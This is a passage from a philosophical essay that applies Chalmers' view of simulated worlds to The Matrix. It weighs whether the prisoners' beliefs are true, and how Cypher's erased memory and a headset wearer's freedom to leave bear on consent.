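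Chalmers makes an exception for newcomers. If someone connected you to a simulation yesterday without your knowledge, and you now think you are in a Las Vegas casino, you are wrong, because your idea of Las Vegas comes from the world where you have spent your life. His argument is therefore far more reassuring for people born in a simulation than for people tricked into one. Someone wearing her own headset does not need this reassurance because she knows where she is. Cypher, who grew up in the Matrix, would probably have true beliefs about his new surroundings once back in it, but false beliefs about his past.

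Mann and Hochenedel's *Evil Demons, Saviors, and Simulacra in The Matrix* opens with the speech in which Morpheus explains the Matrix to Neo. Morpheus complains that the machines have hidden the truth from Neo, and that Neo is a slave, born into "a prison for your mind". If Chalmers is right, the first complaint is weaker than it seems, because Neo's beliefs about his hair, his friends and the weather were true. The second is unaffected, because a prisoner can have true beliefs about his prison and still not be free.

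Chalmers accepts that people in a matrix might have much less control over their lives than they think, and replies that the same would be true in any world with an interfering god. This shows that the problem isn't peculiar to simulations, but it doesn't justify how the prisoners in The Matrix are treated, since a god who bred people for their body heat would also be a tyrant. The prisoners are missing mainly one fact, that they are captives, and without it they can neither agree to their situation nor object to it.

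Cypher agrees to return to the Matrix, but he also asks the machines to erase his memory of agreeing. He could not change his mind after that, because he would not know there was anything to leave. A headset wearer can change her mind at any time, and that matters more than how lifelike the picture is. She would be less free to leave if her job and all her friends moved into a virtual world owned by one company, even though she would still know it was virtual.
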